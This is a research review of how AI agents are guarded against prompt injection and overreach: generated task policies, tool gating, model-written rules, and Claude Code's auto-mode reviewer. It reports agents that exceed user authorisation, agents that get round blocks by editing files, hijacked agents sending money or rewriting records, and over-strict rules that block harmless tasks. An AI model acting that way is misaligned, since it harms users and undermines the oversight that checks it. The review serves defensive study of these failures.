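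Tiffany and colleagues paired AgentDojo's 97 tasks with the attacks in the same suite, which gave 949 cases. They also used Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Tool Decathlon*. Its 108 tasks span 32 applications and 604 tools and take about 20 turns on average. Scripts check the final state of each application. Toolathlon includes no attacks, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote 212 that target the tools and data each task needs. Because of the cost, they ran only Gemini 3.8 Flash on the full set and tested the other three models on 20 tasks with 40 attacks.

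The table shows the share of attacks that a generated list of allowed tools and Sapien each rule out. The Toolathlon figures are for the 40-attack subset.

| Model | AgentDojo, tool list | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon, tool list | Toolathlon, Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
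| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |

On AgentDojo, the list of tools stops most attacks because the attacks usually need a tool that the task does not. It admits 13% to 17% of them, close to the 17% of cases in which Debenedetti and colleagues found the task's own tools were enough for the attack. Toolathlon's attacks mostly use tools the task needs, so the list does much worse there. On the full set of 212, Sapien ruled out 64.6% and the list 32.4%. The differences between models on the subset are less certain, since Sapien's scores range from 25 to 34 attacks out of 40.

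Tiffany and colleagues describe the list of tools as Conseca-style, but Conseca's policies also limit arguments, as Alice's did. The experiment doesn't include a policy that limits arguments without using earlier results, so it cannot show how much of Sapien's advantage comes from remembering what the agent has read and how much comes from limiting arguments at all.

Most of the attacks that Sapien let through (82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon) depended on the meaning of text. In one Toolathlon task, for example, the agent compiles interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to change a candidate's rejection to "strong hire". The agent writes to the correct file with the correct tool, and only the content is wrong. One AgentDojo attack, in which the agent is told to output a sentence, accounted for 36% of the cases let through on that benchmark. It involves no tool call, so no rule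 on tool calls could stop it.

### What the policies cost, and what the measure assumes

Sapien had little effect on the number of tasks completed. Depending on the model, an agent with Sapien completed one to five fewer AgentDojo tasks than an unrestricted agent. On the full Toolathlon set, its success rate was within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. Across the four models' runs on the smaller set, it completed 43 of 80 tasks and the unrestricted agent completed 45.

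Most of the failures came from the model's guesses about data it had not seen. One policy required a hotel called "London Luxury Hotel", the name used in the request, but the database listed it as "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, agents resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo, 11 of the 20 task runs with a blocked call failed, usually because that call would have completed the task.

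Sapien also made the agents slower. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Toolathlon tasks took an average of 679 seconds, compared with 548 without a policy. On AgentDojo, the average was 66 to 144 seconds, depending on the model, compared with 12 to 62 without a policy.

The security figures assume that the model writing the initial policy is honest and follows its instructions, although it may make mistakes. They also assume that tools behave as documented. The malicious tool copies in ToolGuardian would violate that assumption because they kept the descriptions of the honest tools.

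The user's request also has to be clear. Sapien produces a broad policy for a vague request such as "handle my inbox", and a hijacked agent can then do harm within that policy. Toolathlon tests this only in part, because although its requests are deliberately short and imprecise, the agent can work out what the user wants from the files and records it finds. The model writing a Sapien policy does not see those files and records, which may explain some of the loose policies.

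### Hiding dangerous tools

The systems described so far decide whether to block a dangerous call after the agent proposes it. Risk-Aware Causal Gating, the method in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026), hides a tool until the agent needs it and is authorised to use it. During the inbox task, `send_money` would never appear among the agent's tools.

Each tool has a description of the facts it requires, the facts it produces and its risk level. A risky tool also has an authorisation condition. For example, `transfer_funds` requires the fact `payment_confirmed`, which only a trusted confirmation step may set. The software searches for a route to the user's goal with the lowest score,

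`cost + λ × risk`

where low-, medium- and high-risk tools count as 0, 1 and 4, and `λ` controls how strongly the search avoids risk. It then shows the agent only the next tools on that route. If a tool lacks authorisation, the software offers a step that can provide it. If no such step exists, it keeps the tool hidden and asks for outside help.

Iyer and Suresh Babu tested the method on 80 tasks with three versions of an attack on each. Under an earlier method that ignored risk, each of seven models made the attacker's high-risk call in 25% of the trials. With the new method, no model made that call, and the models still completed every task that needed a risky tool. The test's design made the models' results identical, because a quarter of the tasks contained a dangerous shortcut that the earlier method exposed, and no model can call a tool that the software hides. The researchers wrote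 the tasks and attacks themselves and have not tested the method on AgentDojo.

In a separate test, a simple program acting as the agent completed every task with `λ` set to 2, but at 0.5 it failed half of those that needed authorisation. It failed these because the search had selected the dangerous shortcuts, which the software did not unlock.

The guarantee depends on who can set the authorisation facts. When Iyer and Suresh Babu let planted text set them, the rate of injected calls returned to 25%. An office agent would have this problem if a sentence in an email could mark a payment as confirmed. Even when the authorisation is genuine, the method does not check a tool call's arguments. Once the user has confirmed a refund and `transfer_funds` becomes available, a hijacked agent can send the money to an attacker.

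### Written principles and the user's request

None of these policy-writing models works from a constitution like those in the earlier experiments. Conseca's model receives example policies. Progent's instructions contain one general principle, least privilege (allowing only what the task needs). Sapien's instructions mainly explain how to write a policy. In all three systems, the user's request largely determines what the agent may do.

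Progent also lets people write general rules that the policy for a particular task cannot override. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues used these rules only to allow harmless tools that read information. Risk-Aware Causal Gating does rely on written criteria: whether an action is reversible, whether outsiders can see it and whether it transfers something of value. But people applied them, with two annotators labelling the tools and choosing the higher risk level whenever they disagreed.

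Even when a request makes clear which payment to make, a payment of that size may still need the user's confirmation. Tiffany and colleagues leave the question of when to confirm out of Sapien because the answer depends on how reversible the action is and how much risk the user accepts. They suggest adding a separate confirmation policy, where a written principle such as "irreversible actions need the user's explicit authorisation" would be useful.

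Written policies also have gaps. In one attack on *NOMOS*, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had mentioned in the request. The written policy did not forbid this, so the checks allowed it.

### Whether people still need to check the policies

Tiffany and colleagues conclude that current models can provide strong protection "without humans writing or auditing policies". Their tests support this relative to having no policy or using a list of tools. They did not compare Sapien's policies with ones an expert had written or corrected, so the tests cannot show that an audit is unnecessary.

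The researchers' analysis of the failures allows a rough estimate of what an audit might add. Sapien admitted 75 attacks on the full Toolathlon set. The researchers attribute 16% of the Toolathlon failures to policies that were looser than necessary, such as one that allowed changes anywhere in a folder rather than to a single file. If that share applies to the full set, correcting those policies would stop about 12 more attacks and raise the success rate from 64.6% to about 70%. Most of the other failures involved the content of a file or message, so catching them would require checking what the agent wrote as well as the policy.

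Other researchers have kept people involved. The ActGov system requires an administrator to confirm its rules. In *Environment Steering* (2026), a model wrote policies for individual tasks and the researchers checked them by hand, but acknowledged that some might still be too strict or too permissive. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tests its enforcement software with both high-quality policies and model-selected policies, because even perfect enforcement cannot make up for a missing rule. Tsai and Bagdasarian, who also worked on Sapien, expected developers to combine Conseca with expert-written policies or user confirmation for high-risk actions.

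## Model-written rules compared with human-written rules

Few researchers have tested model-written rules alongside human-written ones to see how they compare. Mondl and colleagues compared generated rules with 23 hand-coded medical rules, but their results don't settle the question because the generated set included translations of that code. Two other papers come closer because their researchers wrote rules by hand and then had a model write rules in the same language.

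### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, designed a small language for rules about agents. A rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the conditions that must hold) and an enforcement (what the software then does). In this language, the office agent's payment default might look like this:

```
rule @confirm_payment
trigger send_money
check
    !payee_named_by_user
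enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the software asks the user about any payment to a payee the user didn't name. Each condition is a short Python function that checks the request and the trajectory so far. A rule can instead stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or make the agent's model reconsider.

Wang and colleagues wrote rules for an agent that runs code, a simulated household robot and a self-driving car. They then had OpenAI's o1 write rules for the same agents. They gave o1 a description of each agent and its tools, along with three developer-written rules and their Python functions. For the code agent and the robot, they also gave it a tenth of the risky cases and tested its rules on the rest. For the robot, they had also condensed the hazards into ten guidelines, such as keeping items that cannot be heated off stove burners, so o1 was turning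 written principles into rules.

| Agent | Risky cases in o1's test | Stopped by o1's rules | Stopped by hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 675 | 87.26% | over 90% |
| Household robot | 225 | 95.56% | 100% |
| Self-driving car | 8 | 62.5% (5 of 8) | 100% |

The two figures for code are not directly comparable. In the test of the hand-written rules, the agent ran code for only 422 of 750 risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. o1's figure corresponds to 589 of 675 cases, which is more than the agent ran in the first test, so the two tests must have counted cases differently. The researchers inspected the 333 programs flagged by the hand-written rules and judged 58 of them harmless.

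The paper's labels for the robot results are confusing. Its abstract gives o1's rules a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. But the results section describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which is recall. The arithmetic supports this reading, since 215 of 225 risky cases is 95.56%. No whole number of cases out of 225 gives 70.96%, but if the rules also stopped 88 harmless tasks, their precision would be

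`215 / (215 + 88) = 70.96%`

The labels therefore appear to be swapped. The rules missed 29% of the dangerous cases under the published labels. If the labels are reversed, the rules missed about 4%, but 29% of the tasks they stopped were harmless.

Wang and colleagues describe some model-written rules that were too strict and others that were too lenient. One guideline told the robot not to pour liquids, to prevent unsafe results, and o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. The hand-written rule stops the robot only when the target isn't on a list of things that may get wet. The o1 rule is a fair reading of a vague guideline, and Wang and colleagues recommend stating requirements more precisely. Among the lenient rules, one failed to classify heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe, and some rules for the code agent protected only the sensitive files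 named in the examples.

The hand-written robot rules slightly reduced the completion rate for safe tasks, from 58.62% to 54.26%. Wang and colleagues report no such figure for the rules o1 wrote, so the effect of those rules on safe tasks is unknown.

o1 saw no sample scenarios for the car. Its rules failed in two scenarios because they did not specify the right response to traffic lights. They failed in a third because they limited speed in fog or rain only in the fast lane. Even some of the successes were poor driving. To prevent collisions, o1's rule stops the car suddenly whenever an obstacle is within five metres, while the comparison rule adjusts the distances for following, yielding and overtaking once a vehicle is within ten. A test that counts only violations gives both rules full marks. Wang and colleagues call the comparison rules manually implemented, but they took them from FixDrive,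 an earlier system for repairing driving behaviour automatically, so people may not have written all of them from scratch.

### AIR

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) uses similar rules to deal with harm after it has happened. When the agent uses a tool that triggers a rule, the agent's model, GPT-5, checks whether the result matches a condition written in ordinary language. For example, if the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, the rule requires it to delete the copy and check for others. The agent then abandons the task and writes a second rule to block similar plans in future.

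Conditions in ordinary language are easier to write than code but slower to check. AIR raised the average time for safe robot tasks from 27 to 40 seconds, whereas AgentSpec's Python conditions took one to three milliseconds to evaluate. The result of an ordinary-language check also depends on how GPT-5 interprets the rule.

Xiao and colleagues first wrote the rules by hand. They then gave GPT-5 a description of each agent and its tools, sample risky tasks, and three example rules written by developers, and tested GPT-5's rules without correcting them. The table compares the two sets of rules. The figures for the hand-written rules combine the paper's results for individual types of risk.

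| Agent | Author of rules | Incidents | Detected | Damage repaired | Recurrence prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Researchers | 567 | 95.6% | n/a | 94.4% |
| Code | GPT-5 | 557 | 84.6% | n/a | 91.0% |
| Household robot | Researchers | 143 | 100% | 93.7% | 96.5% |
| Household robot | GPT-5 | 149 | 96.0% | 88.8% | 90.2% |
| Computer use | Researchers | 47 | 93.6% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Computer use | GPT-5 | 44 | 88.6% | 84.6% | 89.7% |

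The last two columns appear to be shares of the detected incidents, except for the code agent, where the last column is a share of all incidents. The code agent has no repair figure because much of the damage it does cannot be undone.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that generated rules can approach the effectiveness of hand-written ones, but GPT-5's rules did worse on every measure. The clearest gap is in detecting harmful code, where GPT-5's rules missed 86 incidents and the hand-written rules missed 25. For the computer-use agent, the difference in detection is only two incidents, which could easily be chance. For the robot, the researchers wrote 31 rules and GPT-5 wrote 20, so part of the gap there may come from having fewer rules. The test totals match the full sets of tasks, which suggests that the tests included the sample tasks GPT-5 had already seen. This may have slightly inflated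 the results for its rules.

Xiao and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's rules were too narrow. For instance, a condition about putting a metal fork in a microwave misses other hazardous objects. Other rules were too abstract. A warning that a microwave may cause a fire doesn't identify a specific dangerous action, and it increases false alarms. Some of the repairs were impossible, such as restoring a file that the agent had permanently deleted.

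The researchers argue from these errors that people should check and correct generated rules, but they did not test corrected rules, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Another experiment shows that the repair instructions matter. Without any, the robot repaired 81.0% of incidents and the computer-use agent 76.6%. Repair rates were higher with GPT-5's instructions and highest with the researchers' own, although these results come from separate runs.

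Xiao and colleagues tested only the hand-written rules for false alarms. They found none in 50 safe robot tasks or 35 safe browser tasks, though the agent completed only eight of the browser tasks. The lack of similar figures for GPT-5's rules is a serious gap, because the abstract conditions described above are the kind most likely to interrupt harmless work.

The evidence for the rules that AIR writes after an incident has a similar gap. Over three rounds of the same 100 tasks, incidents fell from 54 to 0 for the code agent and from 67 to 2 for the robot. The rules prevent the failures that prompted them and close variants, but the experiment did not measure how many harmless plans they blocked.

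### Expert judgements of security rules

A larger comparison comes from computer security, where teams write detection rules that search logs or network traffic for signs of an attack. These rules raise alerts and don't usually limit an agent, but writing them also requires turning a description of harm into an exact condition.

Meng, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Studying Detection Rule Generation as a Unified Task*, took 300 human-written rules in three rule languages. They used three descriptions of each rule: the original, a statement of what the rule should detect, and a statement of the conditions it should check. The model Qwen3.8-27B then wrote new rules from each description using four methods. The best method first gave the model 15 existing rules whose purpose or logic resembled the description. For each description, GPT-5.6 Sol compared every pair of rules, including the human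 original, with their sources hidden.

A statistical model turned these 9,000 comparisons into scores. If a human rule has score `h` and a generated rule has score `g`, the human rule's expected share of wins, counting a tie as half, is

`1 / (1 + exp(−(h − g)))`

Human-written rules scored 3.08 overall, compared with 2.11 for the best model-written rules and 0 for those written without examples. These scores imply that human-written rules would win about 73% of comparisons with the best model-written rules and 96% with those written without examples. Human-written rules ranked first in all nine combinations of language and description, and their expected win rate against the best method ranged from 61% to 85%.

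The design favours the human rules, because the researchers built the requests from them. The human rules' lead over the best method was smallest, in all three languages, when the request was the rule's original description instead of one that a model had derived from the rule. Part of that lead therefore probably comes from how the requests were made. The study measured how well each rule met the request, but did not test how many attacks it would detect in use.

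Three security experts judged 270 of the pairs to check the model judge. They agreed with each other 81.1% to 85.2% of the time, and with GPT-5.6 Sol 76.7% to 85.9% of the time. Given this disagreement among experts, 80% agreement with a single expert is close to the practical limit for a judge, and a difference of a few points is weak evidence of a judge's quality. Averages over many pairs can still reveal a difference between two authors' rules. But whether a single rule is as good as an expert's may depend on which expert is asked, much as judgments of agents' behaviour depended on the annotator.

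### Rules that are too strict or too permissive

o1's robot rules mostly erred by blocking harmless tasks, if the precision and recall labels are swapped. Research on cloud computing is often cited for the opposite problem. Shastri, Hanafy and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Auto Configuration for Transient IoT Device Collaboration*, for example, summarise an earlier study as finding that model-written access policies tended to be overly permissive.

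In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (Vatsa, Patel and Eiers, 2025), a software engineer described 47 policies for Amazon's cloud in loose terms, and GPT-4 wrote a policy from each description. Software then compared the requests that each new policy allowed with those that the original allowed. Most of GPT-4's policies were "incomparable" with the originals, meaning they allowed some requests that the originals denied and denied others that the originals allowed.

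The researchers judged GPT-4's policies "too broad" by manual inspection and attributed the problem to imprecise requests. The policies were more precise in most cases when the engineer used a structured format that named the user, the action and the resource. The original policies were also an imperfect standard, because forty of them came from online forums where people had posted them to get feedback or fix problems.

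In both the ban on pouring and the broad cloud policies, the model wrote a condition that covered too much. An overly broad condition makes a rule too strict if the rule forbids something, as the ban does, and too permissive if it allows something, as the cloud policies do. In their later study of policy summaries, Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a request about storage for logs and backups that could become a permission for any storage with "log" or "backup" in its name.

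| | Condition too broad | Condition too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that forbids | Blocks harmless actions: the robot may not pour anything | Lets harm through: the rule protects only the files named in the examples |
| Rule that permits | Lets harm through: the agent may read anything with "log" in its name | Blocks harmless actions: the agent may book only "London Luxury Hotel", which the database lists as "London Luxury" |

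The information a model receives affects whether its rules are too broad or too narrow. Models given vague guidelines wrote broad conditions, and those given specific examples sometimes wrote narrow ones. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that a model's rules for catching malicious emails were narrower than human-written ones. The paper acknowledges that the model had seen only one email, while the human rule writers had worked from a large collection.

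A model can also fail to write any usable rules. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a directly prompted model produced a fully correct policy for fewer than one in six of 372 sets of requirements. Its main failure was producing no usable policy, which locks out legitimate users if the software denies access unless a policy allows it. The policies it did write sometimes left out restrictions. Among 77 policies that could be compared with a more structured method, eight needed rules denying access, and the directly prompted model wrote complete denial rules for three of them.

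A safeguard can be permissive even if the individual rules in it are conservative. AgentSpec and AgentGuard both let the agent do anything that no rule mentions, so o1's ban on pouring was strict, but any hazard its rules didn't cover stayed possible. If the software denies unlisted actions, as Progent does, omitting a permission reduces the agent's usefulness rather than its safety. Denying unlisted actions doesn't help with permissions that are too broad, which still need a separate check.

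Blocking an action is also not always safe. A car that stops suddenly may be hit from behind, and an agent that never pays the rent costs its user a late fee. In such cases, a conservative default has to specify a safe alternative, such as slowing down instead of stopping.

### People correcting a model's drafts

Neither AgentSpec nor AIR reports how long people took to write the rules, so the studies cannot show how much work a model saves. The people who wrote the rules were also unusual because they had designed the rule languages and worked from detailed descriptions of the risks in the test data. A company's security specialist would know more about its systems but less about the language, and an ordinary user might know little about either.

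Ordinary users may write quite different rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 35 participants wrote 140 permission rules for an agent, choosing "ask" for 114 (81.4%), "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Most of these rules are conservative in that they require authorisation, but they leave the decisions for later and so add to the prompts that users tend to ignore. A model could match or beat these users and still fall well short of an expert.

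Xiao and colleagues recommend a third arrangement, in which a model drafts the rules and a person corrects them. Wang and colleagues also intend users to review and approve generated rules. But both papers tested the model's rules without human correction, and the evidence on correction comes mainly from computer security.

Experts can find mistakes in model-drafted rules. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), security experts checked such rules for detecting network intrusions. In a simple scenario, they marked 70% of the rules as flawed or in need of changes, and were more confident than in any other scenario. One noticed that a rule monitored port 22, but the program used port 2222. Another found a rule whose alert described one kind of attack while its condition checked for a different protocol. Finding these mistakes required knowledge of the particular network or close reading of the rule.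 The 70% figure does not show how many flaws the experts missed, or whether revising the drafts would have been faster than starting again.

*RulePilot* (2025) measured how long people took to write rules with and without a model's help. The participants were junior analysts with a little background in security monitoring and people with none. With help, they finished sooner, and their rules were more often valid and closer to the intended meaning, as judged by an expert. This is good evidence that a model can help beginners, but it doesn't show whether the beginners improved on what the model would have written alone, or whether an expert would benefit as much.

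Reviewers may have most trouble with excessive permissions, which can go unnoticed until someone exploits them, whereas people soon complain about a rule that blocks too much. In another part of their user study, Vatsa and colleagues gave 41 graduate students and software engineers a policy in which several narrow restrictions surrounded one statement that allowed access to all of a company's storage. Twenty-five (61%) correctly listed everything the policy allowed when they read the policy itself. All 41 did so with the software-calculated summary, though by then they had already seen the policy once.

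A second model would be a weak replacement for these reviewers. When models predicted whether a policy would allow or deny a request, the best reasoning model was right 67.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

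## AI review and human approval in deployed coding agents

Many developers already let a model approve their agent's actions. Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send a risky command to a model reviewer instead of the user. Anthropic has published a large comparison between its reviewer and people. Those people were approving prompts, so the comparison doesn't measure how well experts write or check rules.

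### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

A high approval rate is weak evidence that users are careless. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who studied every prompt would still approve nearly all of them. Other figures are better evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them but only 3% of permission prompts, though they may reject a plan because it is unsatisfactory rather than dangerous. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allows some shell commands (typed instructions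 to the operating system), and many of these rules allow any Python program to run.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Some users also supervise differently. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

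### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is the Claude Code setting that replaces most prompts with a model reviewer. Each tool call goes through up to four steps.

1. **Fixed rules.** Software allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, and edits to files inside the project. It also applies the user's own permission rules, but suspends very broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python program.
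2. **Fast check.** Shell commands, web requests and most other calls go to the reviewer, which gives a one-word answer on whether to block. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. **Second check.** If the fast check flags a call, the model reads the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.
4. **After a block.** The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it stops.

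The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action. It removes the results because they may contain planted instructions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an outside study, reports that an agent's justifications make model approvers more likely to accept violations. However, removing this material leaves the reviewer without some facts. If the agent cancels job "abc123", for example, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up. A separate detector scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

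The default list has more than 20 block rules. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing safeguards on systems that other people share. Anthropic's documentation sorts the rules into four levels:

- **Hard denials** always block an action, even if the user asked for it.
- **Soft denials** block an action unless an exception or the user's request covers it.
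- **Exceptions** permit routine actions that a soft denial would otherwise block.
- **Explicit user intent** overrides the remaining soft denials, but only if the user described the exact action.

For example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared code repository, but "force-push this branch" does. The office agent's payment default would be a soft denial in this scheme, because it blocks a payment until the user asks for that specific payment.

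The default settings are mostly conservative. The reviewer trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the online repositories linked to it. It treats a company's other domains and storage as external until someone lists them, and any server with "prod" in its name as sensitive. But at least one default has loosened since March, when the rules blocked pushing code directly to a project's main branch. By October, auto mode allowed pushes to any branch of the current repository except those with names such as "production", which the reviewer still judges individually. Anthropic's published tests therefore apply to earlier versions of the rules.

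### AI feedback on a user's own rules

Users can add their own rules in ordinary language. The command `claude auto-mode critique` has a model review these rules and flag any that are ambiguous, redundant or likely to cause false positives. This review resembles the critique step in constitutional AI, except that the model critiques a rule instead of an answer.

Anthropic gives no accuracy figure for the command, so outsiders cannot tell how many of its objections are sound or how many faulty rules it passes. It mostly looks for faults that make a rule unclear or too strict, and its description does not mention missing rules or exceptions that allow too much.

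A second command, `/auto-mode-setup`, has Claude Code draft settings. Claude Code reads the project's files, the user's existing settings, and the server and command names from recent sessions. It then proposes a description of the user's systems, including the places the reviewer should trust, and sometimes rules as well. The user accepts or discards the whole draft and can edit it afterwards.

An incomplete list of sensitive servers can be less safe than no list. By default, the reviewer protects every server with "prod" in its name, but once the settings name particular sensitive servers, it protects those instead. A draft that listed two production servers and missed a third would therefore remove the default protection from the third. A user who checked only whether each entry was correct would not notice the omission.

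### Anthropic's tests in March

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of tool calls. The first contained 10,000 calls from its employees' ordinary work. The second contained 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. In each case, an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The third contained 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data.

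| Measure | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, ordinary calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False negatives, overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| False negatives, synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because the test set has only 52 actions. If the reviewer missed nine of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The test may also underestimate the true rate, because the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and Anthropic used the same 52 actions to tune the reviewer and choose what it reads.

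In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it took "Clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed code change) as consent to a force-push, which the user had not mentioned. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix outweighed its benefits.

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 actions, the published rates would give these results.

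| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 400 | 99,500 | 99,900 |

Only about 17% of the blocked actions would be dangerous. This is tolerable because, after a wrong block, the agent usually needs only one more attempt. With the fast check alone, the reviewer would let through about seven dangerous actions instead of 17, but it would block nearly 8,500 harmless ones. Adding the second check would let through about ten more dangerous actions but prevent some 8,100 wrong blocks.

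Retries could raise the risk. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a denial. If each attempt at the same harmful result had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three would succeed is

`1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%`

The reviewer would probably judge similar attempts similarly, so the true figure should be lower. Anthropic also instructs the agent not to work around a block.

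### The study of 1,053 testers

For its August comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Once per session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, and auto mode judged the same commands.

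| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The table also shows that these testers would have added little to auto mode's review. They blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If either could block a command, the combined block rate would be 89.6%.

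The gap is far too large to be chance, but the study's conditions limit what we can conclude from it. Anthropic designed the comparison and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, after a run of routine ones that encouraged quick approval. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the reviewer blocked harmless commands in the study.

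The planted commands may have been easier for the reviewer to judge than real ones. Because the software swapped them in, the user had probably said nothing that could be mistaken for consent, so the reviewer only had to recognise danger. Most of the misses examined in March, by contrast, came from misreading the user's intent.

Anthropic responds to the criticism that its baseline was weak by saying it meant to compare auto mode with "an average user clicking through prompts". It says hiding the purpose from testers is standard practice, and cites outside attacks on the reviewer and data from real sessions as further evidence. It does not claim that auto mode matches careful review. In March it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for users who examine every action, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

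This is a reasonable basis for choosing a default, because a default mostly affects people who would otherwise click through, but it does not make 13.6% a general estimate of human review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. They approved or denied every action from a plain-language description and blocked 59.6% of those that overreached. These actions were milder than Anthropic's, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, and made up a much larger share of the prompts. The contrast suggests that performance depends heavily on how many prompts people see and how clearly each one describes the action.

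Another 44 participants worked with a model reviewer that either allowed an action or referred it to them. It referred all seven unrequested actions, and the participants blocked 53.9% of them. The difference from 59.6% could easily be chance. The reviewer cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 but left the decision on every harmful action to a person, so referring an action did not stop it if the person approved.

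### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

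These sessions involved real work, unlike the tester study, but the comparison is weaker in other ways. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. A model did the grading, and Anthropic does not report checking the model's grades against human ones.

The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety software flags. Suppose manual and auto mode had the same total number of sessions, and serious harm occurred in 63 sessions in each mode. If the software flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented no harm. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, or the rate of harm across all sessions.

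### Independent tests of auto mode

No outside group appears to have repeated the tester study, but two have tested auto mode on other tasks. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for work on software infrastructure. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open which target the agent should act on, how far it should go or how much risk was acceptable. Among 253 actions that changed something, auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authorisation (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

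Part of the problem was that auto mode allows edits to project files without review, and these made up more than a third of the actions. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. Of the 160 actions the reviewer did see, it blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so its decisions on these tasks were no better than chance. Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose ambiguous requests on purpose. The result does confirm that the reviewer has most trouble working out what a vague request authorises.

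Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, studied commands whose text doesn't show what they do. `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but a project's settings determine what it deletes, and in one of their examples it also removes the source code. Auto mode's reviewer can read a script among the agent's tool calls if the agent wrote it, but not if the script was already in the project.

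Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on 682 tasks in which the obvious way to meet a reasonable request causes harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. The agent also completed fewer tasks safely with auto mode, 44.0% compared with 57.4%. In a second set of 102 tasks, the harm was hidden inside a tool that the user asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval step.

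These figures reflect auto mode's design more than Anthropic's product, because neither the agent (GLM-5.3-Flash) nor the reviewer (GPT-5.6 Luna) used an Anthropic model. The agent without an approval step also ran in different software, which may account for some of the difference.

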